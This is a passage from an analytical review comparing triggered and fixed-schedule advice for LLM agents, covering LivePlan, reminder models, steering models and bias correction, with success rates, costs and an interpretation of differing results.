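LivePlan, by contrast, lost only 11, far fewer than an ordinary rerun would. One plausible reason is that its rules also catch accidental failures, such as an agent about to submit without having written a fix. The count also leaves out runs without an intervention, which were more common with LivePlan than with the timed advisor.

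Chance also affects the overall lead. If two equally good methods disagreed as often as two runs without help, they would typically end up about 5 to 7 tasks apart. LivePlan's lead of 14 tasks with DeepSeek-V3 is about twice that, while its lead of 6 with Gemini could easily be chance. Across the three agents, LivePlan led by 29 tasks, compared with a typical chance gap of about 11. This is fairly good evidence that LivePlan was better than the timed advisor as a whole.

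The researchers then looked only at tasks that had the same outcome in both runs without help. LivePlan still came first with every agent, but its lead over the timed advisor shrank from 5.3 to 3.2 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3, from 2.3 to 0.5 for Gemini and from 3.4 to 2.1 for MiniMax. Gemini's remaining lead amounts to a single task. Some shrinkage is likely even if the advantage is real, because this selection removes the borderline tasks where advice is most likely to change the result. The researchers didn't repeat the runs with LivePlan or the timed advisor, so chance may still have affected those results.

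LivePlan called its advisor less often but cost more for two of the three agents. The paper attributes this to longer successful runs. Dividing cost by success rate gives about \$0.44 per solved task for DeepSeek-V3 with LivePlan and \$0.42 with the timed advisor. For Gemini the figures are \$3.66 and \$3.21, and for MiniMax \$0.41 and \$0.59. The table counts only advisor calls, so LivePlan's agents received more messages than it shows if they also got fixed messages between calls.

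### What else differed from the timed advisor

Removing the monitor changed the advisor's information as well as its timing. LivePlan's advisor received the fixed message for the rule that had fired, which identified the problem. The timed advisor had to find the problem by itself, and it gave advice even if there wasn't one. In one run, a mistaken diagnosis was as much the cause of the trouble as bad timing. After step 10, the advisor told DeepSeek-V3 to keep looking for the fault, although the agent had just opened the right place in the code. By the time the advisor suggested a fix, after step 15, the agent had already decided to submit.

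Only LivePlan could block an action. This probably mattered a lot for DeepSeek-V3, which tried to skip a phase in 81% of tasks and got into loops in 96%. Its runs lasted 16 steps on average without help and 30 with LivePlan. The timed advisor made 3.25 calls per task, one every five steps, which implies runs of about 16 to 20 steps. LivePlan therefore seems to have kept this agent working much longer, partly by blocking its attempts to stop. MiniMax-M2.5 skipped a phase in only 2% of tasks and looped in 10%, so blocking can explain little of LivePlan's lead with that agent.

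The version with fixed messages had the same rules as LivePlan and could also block actions. It still did worse than the timed advisor with all three agents, though by only one task with MiniMax. Task-specific advice helped more than a well-timed generic message.

The paper describes its timed advisor as similar to Wink, but Wink inserts advice only if it finds a problem, while the timed advisor intervenes at every check. The results are therefore evidence against advising an agent every five steps regardless of what it is doing, but they provide little evidence about checking every five steps and advising only when there is a problem.

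### Other head-to-head tests

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of whether it helps to let a reminder model stay silent. A customer-service agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled 278 simulated cases with tools, while a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, kept notes on the conversation. In one version, the second model could either remind the agent of something in the notes or stay silent at each step. In another version, it had to write a reminder at every step.

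The agent solved 55.0% of the cases without help, 61.2% when the second model could stay silent and 61.5% when it had to speak. The last two results differ by about one case. Wu and colleagues emphasise an average that weights the three kinds of service equally, on which allowing silence leads by 64.3% to 63.5%, but that could also be chance. Showing the agent all the notes at every step raised success only to 58.6%. Choosing which note to mention may have mattered more than choosing when to mention it, although that difference is small too.

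Whether constant advice helps depends on how good the advice is. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* tested the same steering model in two ways on a group of agents that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. The model intervened either at about a quarter of the agents' turns, chosen by its trigger, or every time one agent handed work to another. Without steering, the agents scored 42.5 out of 100 on how closely the words of their answers matched the correct ones.

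| Steering model | Triggered | At every handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −1.0 points, 3.4 interventions per task | −7.1 points, 10.2 interventions |
| Trained | +3.9 points, 2.7 interventions | +5.3 points, 6.0 interventions |

The trigger limited the damage from poor advice. When the advice was good, it gave up about a quarter of the gain but needed fewer than half as many interventions. The trained model showed the same pattern when it steered a single agent, raising the score by 6.7 points with about one message per task and by 17.1 points at the highest frequency tested. When advice is this good, the main reason to use a trigger is to save money.

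Triggers did better than schedules in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026). A small model operated a computer, and a larger one could take over. Two text classifiers ran at every step. If one detected signs that the small model was stuck, the larger model took the next step. When the other detected a completed milestone, the larger model checked the work and took over if something was wrong. The researchers compared this with having the larger model check every 3, 5 or 7 steps, and reported the best of the three intervals.

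On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, the classifiers led to 58.2% success at \$0.05 per task, compared with 55.1% at \$0.07 for the best interval. On WebArena, a set of website tasks, the figures were 58.8% at \$0.21 and 52.5% at \$0.24. Wei and colleagues suggest that the lead was larger on WebArena because its runs last only about ten steps, so a check at a fixed interval easily comes too early or too late. A fixed interval can't reproduce a check at each milestone, but drift doesn't trigger a milestone check either, since it runs whenever the agent finishes something, whether or not the work is right. The correction also involved changing models, so the result may not carry over to reminders.

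Kim, Mancenido and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning*, tried to stop models from relying on stereotypes while they reasoned about short questions. A judge scored each reasoning step, and a CUSUM rule determined when to intervene. When the text contained enough evidence to answer, GPT-4o mini was right 92.1% of the time with no messages, 90.1% with triggered messages and 82.9% with a message every five steps. Triggering did better than the schedule here mostly because it interrupted less. The triggered messages also named the suspected fault, while the scheduled ones were generic, so the comparison does not separate the effect of timing from that of content.

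Another trigger in the same study used a badly chosen signal. It fired when the model preferred the stereotyped answer to "not enough information", even if the text supported the stereotyped answer. Over six models, it turned 3,112 correct answers into wrong ones and repaired only 761. Kim and colleagues also found that the same schedule reached very different shares of the questions depending on the model. A message every five steps reached 99% of the questions for one model, which reasoned at length, and none for another that usually finished within three steps.

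A fixed time can work well if it suits the task. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) reports cases where advice at a fixed step led to more correct answers than advice the agent requested. The paper chose these cases to show that this can happen, so they don't show how often it does. The best step was hard to guess. In one setting, moving the advice from step 3 to step 4 raised success from 17.75% to 30.88%. In tests by Vasudev and colleagues, letting a critic choose when to intervene made little difference compared with intervening equally often without its judgement.

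### Why both results can hold

No experiment has tested why the results differed between the students and the coding agents, so the explanations here are interpretation. The most useful difference to start with is that each study left out a different combination of timing and content.

| | *Prompting Against Persona Drift*: decline slowed by | LivePlan: tasks solved (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini, MiniMax) |
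|---|---|---|
| Generic message, scheduled | 22% and 35% | Not tested |
| Generic message, triggered | 27% and 38% | 25.0%, 18.9%, 54.2% |
| Specific advice, scheduled | Not tested | 28.8%, 26.1%, 54.5% |
| Specific advice, triggered | 87% | 34.1%, 28.4%, 58.0% |

The students' results show that timing mattered little for generic messages, while LivePlan's results show that a trigger may help when the advice is specific. A trigger may be useful mainly because it gives the advisor information about what has gone wrong, which a generic message doesn't use. This would explain both findings, and also why the timed advisor, which had to identify the problem itself, did worse than LivePlan.

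The two kinds of drift also followed different patterns. The students' scores fell from the start in every condition, and most conversations seem to have crossed the threshold at the first opportunity. This resembles drift at a constant, known speed, where a schedule and a trigger would intervene at the same times. The coding agents went wrong less predictably. MiniMax-M2.5's runs lasted 47 steps on average, but LivePlan called the advisor only about 1.5 times per run, and in 17% of tasks it never did. If it had called the advisor every five steps instead, most calls would have come when no rule had fired.

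Corrections also lasted longer for coding agents than for students. A message to a student applied to one reply, and the score usually fell again over the next four turns unless another message arrived. A steady supply of messages helped, and a schedule provides that as well as a trigger does. When a coding agent follows good advice, it writes a fix that stays in the files, so one message at the right moment can be enough. The same message may have no effect if it arrives after the agent has decided to submit.

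An unnecessary message may also be less risky for a student than for an agent with tools. A student who is already in character loses little by hearing the persona again, but a coding agent that is already on track can follow a wrong suggestion and go to the wrong file. The evidence for this last explanation is weaker, because the timed advisor broke about as many successful runs as might have failed by chance. The customer-service agents in the study by Wu and colleagues also used tools, and a reminder at every step did not measurably harm them, perhaps because each reminder repeated an established fact instead of recommending a new plan.
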